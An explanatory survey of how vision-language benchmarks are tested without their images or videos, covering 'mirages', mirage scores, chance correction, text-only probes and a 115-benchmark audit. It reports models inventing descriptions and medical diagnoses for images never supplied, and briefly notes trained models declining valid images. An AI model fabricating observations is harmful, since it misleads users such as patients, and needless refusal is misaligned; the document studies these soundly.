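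With no image supplied, Gemini 3 Pro reported that a Texas license plate read "BYR 3342". GPT-5 identified the tissue on a missing microscope slide as kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, again without supplying one. It diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it gave normal results and refusals combined.

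The mirage rate may be somewhat higher than the rate at which models invent images, because the automated judge, GPT-5, only checked whether an answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. A bare answer such as "Mars" would count as a mirage even if the model described no image.

The rate also depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models had mirage rates of 90% to 100%. This effect may not be general, since an instruction from their study lowered mirage rates in a pilot by Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), reported in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. Models noticed missing images more often in the companies' own chat applications than through the programming interfaces that researchers use, but a line stating that the message had one attachment removed this difference.

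Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the correct answer from an image and a question. The most that a model can lose by ignoring the image, if it makes the best use of the question, is the information that the image adds:

extra loss = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, in bits. If the wording of a yes/no question already makes "yes" 95% likely, an image that determines the answer adds only 0.29 bits, compared with one bit when both answers are equally likely. Ordinary training data also contains no questions with missing images, so the model doesn't learn from it to point out that an image is missing.

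### Mirage-mode and the mirage score

Asadi and colleagues then used mirages to test benchmarks. In what they call mirage-mode, the model gets the usual prompt, which still refers to an image, but no image. The mirage score is the share of its accuracy that the model keeps:

mirage score = accuracy in mirage-mode ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

One study tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini Pro (2.5 and 3) on six benchmarks, three medical and three general, including two video tests. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images or videos. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end. MMMU-Pro, one of the six, is a version of an older benchmark, and its designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

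Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Their own counts include two exceptions, both for Gemini 3 Pro. On MedXpertQA-MM, a test of expert medical knowledge, it answered 758 of the 2,000 questions correctly without images (37.9%), and images added 39.9 points. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, it scored 32.2% without images, and images added nearly 37 points. These counts appear in a later part of the study and may come from a separate run, but they still show that results vary a lot between models. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.2% without images and 65.9% with them, compared with 37.9% and 77.8% for Gemini 3 Pro.

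### Telling the model to guess

In many earlier blind tests, researchers told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues call this guess-mode and compared it with mirage-mode on GPT-5.1. The only difference was that in guess-mode they also told the model that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked for a best guess with reasons.

GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess-mode than in mirage-mode on all three benchmarks, MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Mirage-mode scores were higher in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, guess-mode scores were higher in five, and the two modes tied in two.

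Asadi and colleagues think that the model reasons cautiously from what the question states in guess-mode, but in mirage-mode it invents an image that fits the question and then picks the option that fits the image. For example, given a question about a heavy smoker with a cough, it might describe a mass in the lung and then choose cancer. When it invents the image, the model can draw on associations from training that it doesn't use when it guesses openly, including patterns in how benchmark writers phrase questions and answers.

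There are simpler explanations. The added sentences ask for written reasons, and they conflict with the rest of the prompt, which still tells the model to answer from the image. They may also cause more refusals or hedged answers. Asadi and colleagues tested the contrast on only one model, didn't examine its internal workings, and describe their account of the mechanism as an inference.

Whatever the cause, older blind tests that told models to guess may have underestimated how many questions models can answer from text. This matters most where designers used the test to filter questions. MicroVQA's designers used a guessing prompt to remove questions with language shortcuts, but GPT-5.1 later scored 43.8% on the finished benchmark in mirage-mode, where chance is 20%. Part of that score is probably due to a stronger model and to possible leakage of the benchmark since its release. Scores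 from guessing prompts and mirage-mode aren't comparable, so an evaluator should ideally run both.

Naming the benchmark in the prompt can also affect the result. With images withheld, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned the benchmarks' patterns or seen leaked items. Their main tests included the benchmark names, so an evaluator who leaves the names out may get lower scores.

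### The same scores with chance subtracted

The mirage score includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 80% on a yes/no benchmark with images, and 50% by guessing at random without them, has a mirage score of 62.5%. One of the six benchmarks, the radiology test VQA-RAD, consisted of yes/no questions in this study.

Ye and colleagues correct for this by subtracting chance accuracy from both scores:

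share of margin kept = (blind accuracy − chance) ÷ (full-input accuracy − chance)

GPT-5.1 answered 877 of MedXpertQA-MM's 2,000 questions without images, or 43.85%, and 65.5% with them. The questions have five options, so chance is 20%.

Without the correction: 43.85 ÷ 65.5 = 67%

With the correction: (43.85 − 20) ÷ (65.5 − 20) = 23.85 ÷ 45.5 = 52%

The same calculation for GPT-5.1 on the other two benchmarks for which Asadi and colleagues give counts also lowers the share:

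| Benchmark | Options | Without images | With images | Share of accuracy kept | Share of margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |

About half of GPT-5.1's margin over chance therefore remains when the images are withheld. That is less than 70% to 80%, but still a serious problem for tests of visual understanding.

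Correcting for chance can also change how benchmarks compare. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on BLINK, a test of basic visual perception, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams. Without images, the model kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK and 85% on MathVerse, so the two seem about equally easy to answer from text. After the correction, the shares are 27% and 66%. The BLINK figures imply that the model scored only about 1.3 times chance with the images, so most of the accuracy it kept came from guessing. When a model scores this close to chance, small errors in either score can greatly change the corrected share.

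### Measurements on newer models

Stronger models don't always do well without images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 tasks about things people infer at a glance from a picture or clip, such as whether a car would fit between two others. GPT-6 Astra did best with 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. Without the pictures and clips, it scored 6.6%, about 12% of its original score.

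The format partly explains this. Models had to answer in their own words and meet every point in a list of requirements, with no options to choose from. The model's successes were mostly on questions that offered two possibilities, where it could pick one and make up supporting details. Only four tasks were solved blind on all three attempts. Without the input, GPT-6 Astra scored higher on video tasks (11.7%) than on image tasks (2.4%).

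Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, got a less reassuring result with 1,116 questions about laboratory data such as spectra and microscope images. They tested 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. Without the images, the average score fell 14.5 points, from about 35.5% to about 21%. The models therefore kept roughly 59% of their average score, even though the designers had removed or revised questions that they found answerable from text. Only 9.2% of the answers mentioned that the image was missing. This figure probably understates how often the models could tell, because the prompt asked for an answer without offering the option to decline.

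Other recent benchmarks are in between. On the Korean-language *KMMMU* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 45.2% with images and 20.4% without them. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), whose questions were generated from the images, removing the images lowered models' scores by 34 to 61 points on the basic version of each question.

Ahmed and colleagues ran five commercial models without images on questions from ten domains, such as pathology, documents and video frames. At least one model was right on 46.1% of the questions. This figure is hard to interpret because if five programs guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right 76% of the time. The differences between domains are more informative. Images raised accuracy by 1.2 points in one domain and by 77.3 points in another, so an average over a mixed benchmark can hide whole categories that hardly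 need the image.

Newer studies also find that mirages are common. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with blank, unrelated and matching images and found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%.

### Whether blind success means that a model ignores images

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the practice questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and it came first on that benchmark without any images. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, pointed to this model and took Asadi and colleagues' results as a sign that something is "deeply wrong". The model's success shows that the benchmark's questions can be answered from text, but it is little evidence of what other models do when they have the X-ray.

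A model with a high blind score can still gain a lot from images. GPT-5.1 got 1,310 MedXpertQA-MM questions right with images and 877 without. The difference of 433 is the number of questions it got right only with images minus the number it got right only without them. If it got 100 right only without images, it must have got 533 right only with them. Accuracy alone can't show whether the model also used the images on questions it got right both times, for instance to confirm an answer that was already likely.

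Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages inside two open models while the image was present. They labeled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words when the image was withheld, and genuine if the model instead said it couldn't answer. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activations. On radiology questions, a classifier that compared pairs of answers about the same image reached 97.4% for one model, while one that judged single answers reached 75.0%. They suggest, based on differences between benchmarks, that some mirages come from patterns in the text and others from false visual content that the model builds internally.

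This begins to answer the question that Asadi and colleagues left open, but the labels are indirect. If a model reads a normal X-ray correctly but would also have guessed "normal" without seeing the image, the method can label the correct reading as a mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the labels a proxy and leave testing cause and effect to later work.

Some blind success also comes from knowledge that a benchmark is supposed to test. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of college subjects, without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge the model gained in training, because a text-only model learned almost nothing useful from the patterns in MMMU's questions. They also found that blind scores rose with the size of the language model on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in videos. Narrowing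 down a diagnosis from a patient's history is a real skill for a medical student, but a score earned that way is misleading if someone cites it as evidence that a model can read scans.

Even legitimate knowledge can let a model answer a question about a particular object without seeing it. Brown and colleagues note that a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" fairly well from the usual size of refrigerators. Its score then doesn't show that it can measure anything in a video.

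Asadi and colleagues argue that a model should decline to answer and ask for the missing image. But they told models in the benchmark prompts that an image was provided, and on the multiple-choice medical tests they added that the model "MUST select exactly one answer". A model that answered was therefore also following instructions. The 200 questions they sent without extra instructions are better evidence that models fail to detect a missing image.

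Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models to say that the image didn't fit when a question came with a blank or wrong one. On a held-out test with such images, mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But some models also declined to answer when the image was valid. Across four training runs of one model, this happened in 3.5–25% of cases.

Training models to decline when the image is missing would make blind tests harder to interpret. A model that always declined would have a blind accuracy near zero, even on a benchmark where every answer can be inferred from the question text. To find out whether the questions can be answered from text, an evaluator would need a model that still attempts them.

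## Training a text-only model on the questions to find hidden patterns

A prompted blind test finds only the questions that a model can already answer from text, so it can miss patterns that the model would learn from training on similar questions. VSI-Bench, the test of spatial understanding in videos, includes questions about how many objects of one kind are in a room, and the answer is "2" more than half the time. A model with no information about the benchmark has no basis for favoring "2", so its blind score on these questions may be low. If it were trained on some of these questions with their answers, it could learn to always answer "2" and get most of them right.

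Researchers look for hidden patterns by training a text-only model on some of the questions and correct answers, then scoring it on others. A model trained for this purpose is called a probe.

### Question-only models for images

The first text-only probes date from the early years of visual question answering, the task of answering written questions about pictures. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) trained versions of a model with and without images on DAQUAR, an early set of questions about photographs. The best version with images got 19.43% right, and the best without them got 17.15%. People who guessed without the images got 7.86%.

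*VQA* (2015) introduced a much larger benchmark, with about 760,000 questions. Its question writers had to think of questions that would stump a "smart robot" and that required the image. The results for photographs still followed the same pattern:

| Who answered, and from what | All questions | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| People, question only | 40.81% | 67.60% |
| Trained model, question only | 50.39% | 78.41% |
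| Trained model, question and image | 57.75% | 80.50% |
| People, question and image | 83.30% | 95.77% |

(The scores for people and for models come from different portions of the test set.)

The image added 42 points to people's accuracy but only seven to the model's. Without the image, the model beat people by almost ten points because it had learned which answers were common, while people could rely only on common sense. On yes/no questions, people without the image did slightly worse than a program that always answered "yes", which scored 70.81%. A guessing test with people, like the one for MovieQA, therefore can't rule out patterns that a model could learn.

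The options can reveal even more than the question. *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten, 2016) used Visual7W, a benchmark with three human-written wrong options for each question. The paper's model estimates separately how likely each option is to be correct. Trained on the options alone, it was right 52.9% of the time, about twice the 25% expected by chance. Adding the question raised this to 58.5%, and adding the image as well raised it to 67.1%. The options were most revealing for questions beginning with "when", where the model trained on them alone was right 74.3% of the time.

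### Hypothesis-only classifiers for pairs of sentences

Language researchers found the same problem in natural language inference. In this task, a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The premise corresponds to the image in a visual test, since the label should depend on it.

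Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only their words and pairs of neighboring words. The classifier chose the right label 67.0% of the time on SNLI, a large benchmark whose premises are photo captions. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%.

The patterns came from the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In the guidelines' example, the caption described two dogs running through a field. The true sentence was that there are animals outdoors, the possible one was that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and the false one was that the pets are sitting on a couch.

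Many workers used similar methods. They wrote true sentences by replacing a specific word with a general one such as "animal", and neutral sentences, which might be true, by adding a purpose or a cause. For false sentences they often used "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Length was also a clue, because neutral sentences tended to be longer. Each sentence is fine on its own, so a reviewer who checks them one by one won't notice these patterns.

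In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested ten such benchmarks. Their hypothesis-only model beat the most common label on six of them. On one of the six it scored 86.57%, while the best published system, which used both sentences, had scored 80.6%. To find the words responsible, they calculated how strongly each word points to a label:

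p(label | word) = hypotheses with the word and the label ÷ all hypotheses with the word

As a made-up example, if 100 hypotheses contain "nobody" and 95 of them are contradictions, a classifier that labels every hypothesis containing "nobody" as a contradiction will be right on 95% of them.

Having language models write the questions doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on three sets of hypotheses written by language models, and the classifiers did better than always guessing the most common label. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests language models share some writing habits. Many newer benchmarks, including some film tests, use language models to write their questions.

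### The Test-set Stress-Test

All these probes learned from a separate set of training questions, but many current benchmarks come with test questions only. Brown and colleagues therefore train the probe on the test itself, in a procedure they call the Test-set Stress-Test. It uses cross-validation, a standard method for scoring a model only on data that it didn't train on:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts, or folds.
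2. Train a text-only model on four of the folds, using the questions, the options and the correct answers.
3. Score the trained model on the fifth fold.
4. Start again from the untrained model with a different fold held out, until each fold has been held out once.
5. Average the scores over all the questions, and subtract the score that the same model got before this training.

gain = score on held-out questions after training − score before training

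The main version adapts Qwen2-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. Its score on a multiple-choice question is the probability it gives to the correct option, and on a question with a numerical answer it gets partial credit for coming close. The whole procedure takes about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
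|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The gains come from unrounded scores.)

The gains are largest on VSI-Bench and on CV-Bench, which tests basic perception in images. Both use questions built from fixed templates, so many differ only in the objects they name, and their answers are easy to compare.

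A prompted blind test can miss patterns that a model learns through training, as a comparison with MMStar shows. MMStar's designers had filtered out questions that models could answer blind. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, both close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the two would have seemed about equally resistant to text-only answering. Training then added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

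Random folds can exaggerate the gain, because questions about the same room may be in both the training folds and the held-out fold. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room in the same fold, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what the probe learned applied across rooms.

### Telling remembered knowledge from learned patterns

The model's score before training shows how well it can answer without the image using what it already knew. Subtracting that score in the last step leaves the gain from what it learned from the other questions in the test.

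Training on MMMU's questions lowered the text-only model's score by 0.7 points, so Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's 52.3% score without images mostly to knowledge rather than to patterns in the benchmark. This difference matters to designers because they can't remove a model's knowledge the way they can correct a lopsided answer key.

The −0.7 is weaker evidence than it looks. It measures the change in the probability given to the correct option. When the gain is measured by how often the correct option came first, it is 5.4 points on MMMU, about the same as on MMStar. GPT-4o is also much stronger than the probe and might find patterns that Qwen2-7B can't learn.

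The gain from training can also include more than learned patterns. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those answers the credit expected from guessing. Scoring them as wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to about 18.4 points, but the increase would have come from the model learning the answer format. Repeated runs on CV-Bench also varied by several points. Small differences between benchmarks therefore mean little, but the gap between VSI-Bench and MMMU is too large to be explained this way.

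A second version of the probe identifies the patterns by training a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, on features that Brown and colleagues chose by hand. On VSI-Bench questions that ask for the length of an object's longest side, the random forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that used only the frequency of answers. It did so almost entirely by learning the typical size of each kind of object. Dishwashers in the test average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so guessing the average is nearly always close enough. This works badly for ceiling lights, which average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm.

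Knowledge and patterns in the test can be hard to tell apart. Dishwashers come in standard sizes, so a model might know the answer from its general training or learn it from the test. CV-Bench has a clearer pattern in its questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. "Book" is the answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention a book, while "bookcase" is never the answer in the 42 that mention a bookcase. Brown and colleagues also used the scores of individual questions to decide which ones to remove, and released a smaller version of VSI-Bench called VSI-Bench-Debiased.

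### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model that came first on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *ReXVQA* (2025), reports that the medical model MedGemma scored 83.24%, compared with 77.27% for the best radiologist. It describes this as the first time AI had consistently surpassed experts in interpreting chest X-rays.

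Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters that can't process images, on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public training questions with the images removed. On the private test questions, it scored higher than all the leading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have already learned the test questions.

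The comparison with radiologists is uneven because the model studied 100,000 questions in the same style as the test, which no radiologist does. The result also doesn't show whether a program can diagnose patients. But since a model can beat radiologists on ReXVQA without any X-rays, beating them is weak evidence that a model reads X-rays better than they do, especially if it was trained on ReXVQA's own questions.

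Unlike the Test-set Stress-Test, this comparison doesn't separate patterns from knowledge. Some of the score may come from medical facts the model already knew, such as which findings usually occur together, but Asadi and colleagues attribute the score to hidden cues in the questions and to the structure of the benchmark. The model also wrote explanations of what the missing X-rays showed, and some were indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations, so reading the model's explanations would not have exposed the problem.

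### Constant answers in a medical video benchmark

A single fixed answer can sometimes expose a pattern. In *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models*, Gao, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) checked prompts and scoring rules for surgical videos by trying answers that ignore the video, including the most common answer in the training data and the word "none".

One task concerns the critical view of safety, a set of criteria that surgeons should meet before cutting certain structures during gallbladder removal. A model has to identify when in the video the surgeon first meets each criterion, or output "never met". The standard measure averages two accuracies, one for the time and one for the final status. In most cases the surgeon never meets the criterion within the test video, so a program that always outputs "never met" scores 66.4, higher than any of the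 trained models.

Gao and colleagues replaced the measure with balanced accuracy, on which always answering "never met" scores 50. The best model scored 51.1, which is not clearly better. The old measure had made models look as if they had partly learned the task.

A lopsided measure can also rank models in the wrong order. In another group of tasks, models must identify when an event, such as the use of an instrument, takes place in a clip. In 30% of these questions the event doesn't take place, and the correct answer is "none". Always answering "none" scored 35.9, and no model scored higher without training on the benchmark. Hulu-Med-7B, which answered "none" most of the time, scored 33.5 and so appeared far better than Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 17.4. But on clips that did contain the event, Qwen3.8-27B scored 24.4 and Hulu-Med-7B only 0.6.

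Some prompts also stated the clip's position within the full recording, which is a clue to what the surgeon is doing because operations tend to follow a set order. In a set of stomach surgery videos, predicting the step from position alone was correct for 37% of questions, compared with 7% for always naming the most common step. Gao and colleagues removed the positions from their version of the benchmark.

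### Why a failed probe doesn't clear a test

A test can still have shortcuts even if a probe does no better than chance. As Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, a probe can only find patterns in the part of the input it receives, and some patterns appear only when the parts are combined.

They demonstrated this by adding code words to the sentence pairs in SNLI. Each premise got the word A, C or E, and each hypothesis got B, D or F. The two words together determine the label:

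| Word in the premise | With B | With D | With F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so one code word alone doesn't help predict the label. If the code words are the only clue, a probe given only the hypotheses or only the premises stays at chance. A model given both sentences can look up the label in the table and get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

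The same could happen with images. Suppose a test uses X-rays from two hospitals, each of which prints its name in the corner. All the patients from the first hospital have pneumonia and no fractures, and all those from the second have fractures and no pneumonia. Half of the questions about each hospital's images ask about pneumonia and half about fractures. A model that has the image can answer every question from the hospital's name and the condition in the question, without examining the lungs or the bones. A text-only probe would not detect this flaw, because "yes" and "no" are equally common answers for both conditions.

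Feng and colleagues also found a milder case in the real SNLI data. A classifier scored 70.1% with only the hypothesis, and 74.6% when it also got the last noun of the premise. That one word solved about 15% of the examples that had seemed to need the whole premise:

(74.6 − 70.1) ÷ (100 − 70.1) = 4.5 ÷ 29.9 = 15%

In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the extra word is "camera". Captions often mention people smiling at the camera, so training examples that combine "camera" with "crying" tend to be labeled as contradictions. A person given only the word "camera" wouldn't conclude that the boy isn't crying. In other examples the extra noun may carry useful meaning, so the 15% may not be entirely due to flaws in the data.

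A probe can also fail because it is too weak. SWAG, a 2018 multiple-choice test, uses wrong options chosen because they fooled a group of simple classifiers, most of which lacked part of the input. BERT, a much stronger model that received the full input, then solved the test easily. Different probes can also flag different questions. The two versions of the Test-set Stress-Test each picked 200 VSI-Bench questions to remove, but only about 5% of all the questions picked were on both lists. Brown and colleagues therefore treat a small gain as a lower limit on what a model could learn from the text.

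### Whether it is fair to train on the answers

A possible objection to the Test-set Stress-Test is that its probe trains on the correct answers to four-fifths of the test, which no evaluated model should have seen. A model with no exposure to VSI-Bench won't have learned that "2" is the usual answer, so the pattern can't have raised its score by much.

Brown and colleagues partly accept this, describing the result as a check for designers and not a prediction of how an ordinary model will score. The probe is never scored on a question whose answer it trained on, so its success shows that the questions share a pattern. But a model might still be unable to learn that pattern by legitimate means.

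Their better reply is an experiment that used no test answers. They trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that accepts video, on 10,000 new questions that they generated from videos of other rooms using VSI-Bench's templates.

| LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Bench | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With video | 36.7 | 57.1 | +20.4 |
| Without video | 25.9 | 44.7 | +18.8 |

The second row shows that the model improved almost as much on the same questions without the video as with it. Developers who reported only the first row would seem to have greatly improved the model's understanding of space. Developers often train on questions like those in a benchmark, which teaches a model the same patterns without any cheating. The chest X-ray model also learned from public training questions.

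The objection is stronger for models that haven't trained on similar questions. Jabri and colleagues trained their Visual7W program on the questions and options of a different benchmark. Without images, it scored 41.1% on Visual7W, compared with 58.5% after training on Visual7W itself, so its margin over the 25% chance score fell by about half. A general-purpose model is more like the program trained on the other benchmark, so a probe's score will often overstate how much such a model gains from patterns in the text.

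A model that could have learned a pattern may not rely on it. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI into the examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best full-input model they tested scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the patterns. But the second group may also be harder for other reasons, such as having less typical sentences.

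*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) directly tests whether AI judges rely on misleading cues when they look for the error in a record of another system's work. It moves one such cue within the record and leaves the error in place, so if the judge's answer changes, the cue must be the reason.

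## Replacing a video with captions, single frames or shuffled frames

A blind test removes the whole video, while other ablations remove only part of it by giving a model one frame, written descriptions of the frames, or all the frames in random order. Wu and colleagues list these ablations among the ways to find questions that a model can answer from text, one frame, or things that don't change during the clip. Song and colleagues audited 115 video benchmarks with the same series of these tests, then used the results to pick 840 hard questions for a new benchmark.

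### Five levels of partial input

The 115 benchmarks are English multiple-choice tests that don't require sound. Song and colleagues sampled up to 300 questions from most of them. They use the term "attacker" for a program that tries to answer without the full video, and they sort attackers into five levels by the input each receives.

| Level | What the attacker receives | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
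| Options | The answer options without the question | A program that always picks the most common answer position; Claude Opus 5 |
| Text | The question and options | Gemini 3.5 Flash; Claude Opus 5 |
| Pool | Other questions from the same benchmark with their answers | Programs that copy the answer to a nearly identical question, look up eight similar ones, or learn to predict the answer letter |
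| Frame | The question and options, with either the middle frame or captions of 32 frames | Gemini 3.5 Flash for the frame; Claude Opus 5 for the captions |
| Order | The question and options, with 32 frames in random order or frames from only a tenth of the video | Gemini 3.5 Flash; Qwen3-VL-8B |

A model can answer some questions from the options alone. A question in ExAct, a benchmark on judging physical skills, asks which expert comment fits a video of someone shooting a ball. The four wrong comments refer to "the player" and give a reason for the advice, while the correct one refers to "the participant" and gives no reason. Claude Opus 5 picked the correct option without seeing the question or the video, as it did for 240 of the 300 ExAct questions in the sample.

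One question in MMR-V asks for a suitable title for a video. Ten of the options are generic, such as "Navigating Social Standards", and the correct one names an episode of the series *Black Mirror*. Both blind readers chose the correct title from the text alone.

The pool level is similar to the Test-set Stress-Test, since the attacker learns from the answers to other questions. For example, TimeScope includes a question about what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee. It appears once with a three-minute video and once with an hour-long one, with the same options and answer, so a program that stores the answer to one can reuse it for the other.

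### Exploitability and the break rule

Song and colleagues define the exploitability of a benchmark at each level as the best attacker's margin over chance:

exploitability = accuracy of the best attacker − chance accuracy

The best attacker can come from that level or any earlier one, so exploitability never falls from one level to the next. They compare it with a reference, which is the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames of the video in order. A benchmark breaks at the first level where

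exploitability ≥ (reference accuracy − chance accuracy) − 5 percentage points

The five points are roughly the sampling error of an accuracy measured on 300 questions. Chance accuracy is on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, so the rule depends only on whether the best attacker comes within five points of the reference.

In a hypothetical benchmark with five options per question, chance accuracy is 20%. If the reference model scores 70%, the reference margin is 50 points, so the benchmark breaks once exploitability reaches 45.

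| Level | Best accuracy at this level | Exploitability so far | Breaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 34% | 14 | no |
| Text | 52% | 32 | no |
| Pool | 47% | 32 | no |
| Frame | 66% | 46 | yes |

The pool attackers did worse than the blind readers, so exploitability stays at 32 there. The benchmark breaks at the frame level because a model given captions scored 66%, only four points below the reference. It hasn't broken at the text level, even though a model without the video answered more than half of the questions correctly.

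### Results for 115 benchmarks

Thirty-five benchmarks break before an attacker receives any part of the video: 17 on the options alone, 13 on the question text and five at the pool level. Another 27 break at the frame level and 15 at the order level, while the remaining 38 do not break at any level. Breaking is a much stricter criterion than beating chance. An options-level attacker did significantly better than chance on 78 benchmarks, but only 17 broke at that level.

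The audit also found that frames contribute little on ALLVB, the film benchmark whose questions GPT-4o wrote mostly from scripts. A model answered 73.3% of the questions correctly from the question and options alone, and 72.7% with 32 frames. It got 30 of the 300 questions right only without the frames and 28 right only with them. The small number of frames doesn't explain this result very well, because Claude Opus 5 reached only 76% with 600 frames.

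Benchmarks that test different abilities tend to break at different levels. Of the 45 perception benchmarks, 17 break at the frame level. Of the 18 benchmarks on time and order, ten do not break at any level and six break on the options alone. A designer could therefore work hard to make the order of events matter and still give away the answers through the wording of the options.

### How much depends on the reference model

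A break can also occur when the video is needed. Gemini 3.5 Flash sets the reference score, but Claude Opus 5 reads the captions and is also one of the two blind readers. If Claude reasons better than Gemini, it may match Gemini's score from captions even though it could have scored much higher with the frames.

Song and colleagues checked this by recounting the breaks with Claude Opus 5 as the reference. In a separate recount, they kept only the attacks relevant to each benchmark's claim.

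| First level that breaks the benchmark | Main audit | Claude Opus 5 as reference | Only attacks relevant to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 17 | 13 | 17 |
| Text | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| Pool | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Frame | 27 | 22 | 33 |
| Order | 15 | 14 | 0 |
| None | 38 | 48 | 53 |

With Claude as the reference, ten more benchmarks survive, so the mismatch between models explains some of the breaks but not most. The text and pool breaks occur on the same 18 benchmarks as before. A weak reference has a bigger effect. When Song and colleagues used the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, most breaks moved to earlier levels, because an attacker can match a low score more easily.

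The same problem affects benchmarks that are too hard for the reference model. HourVideo has five options per question, so random guessing scores about 20%. Claude Opus 5 scored 25% with 32 frames and 26% with 512. Random guessing is within five points of the 25% reference, so the benchmark breaks at the first level even if its options reveal nothing. Song and colleagues note that option-level breaks are especially common where the reference is close to chance. The 17 benchmarks in that row therefore include some with leaky options, like ExAct, and others where the reference model gained little from the video.

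For long videos, the 32-frame reference is itself only part of the input. Claude Opus 5 improved from 64% to 91% on TimeScope and from 57% to 75% on LVBench when it received up to 600 frames instead of 32. Extra frames raised scores by five points or more on 18 of the 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes. An attacker that comes close to the 32-frame score on such a benchmark may still be far below the score possible with the whole video.

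The third column of the table leaves out attacks that a benchmark was never meant to resist. A test of object recognition doesn't need its frames in order, and a model taking a test of specialist knowledge is supposed to have some of that knowledge already. Song and colleagues therefore applied the order attacks only to the 18 benchmarks on time and order, and dropped the blind readers for the 32 on reasoning and knowledge. All 15 order-level breaks disappeared, because none was on a benchmark that claims to test order. Six of the reasoning benchmarks that had broken on text now broke on captions instead.

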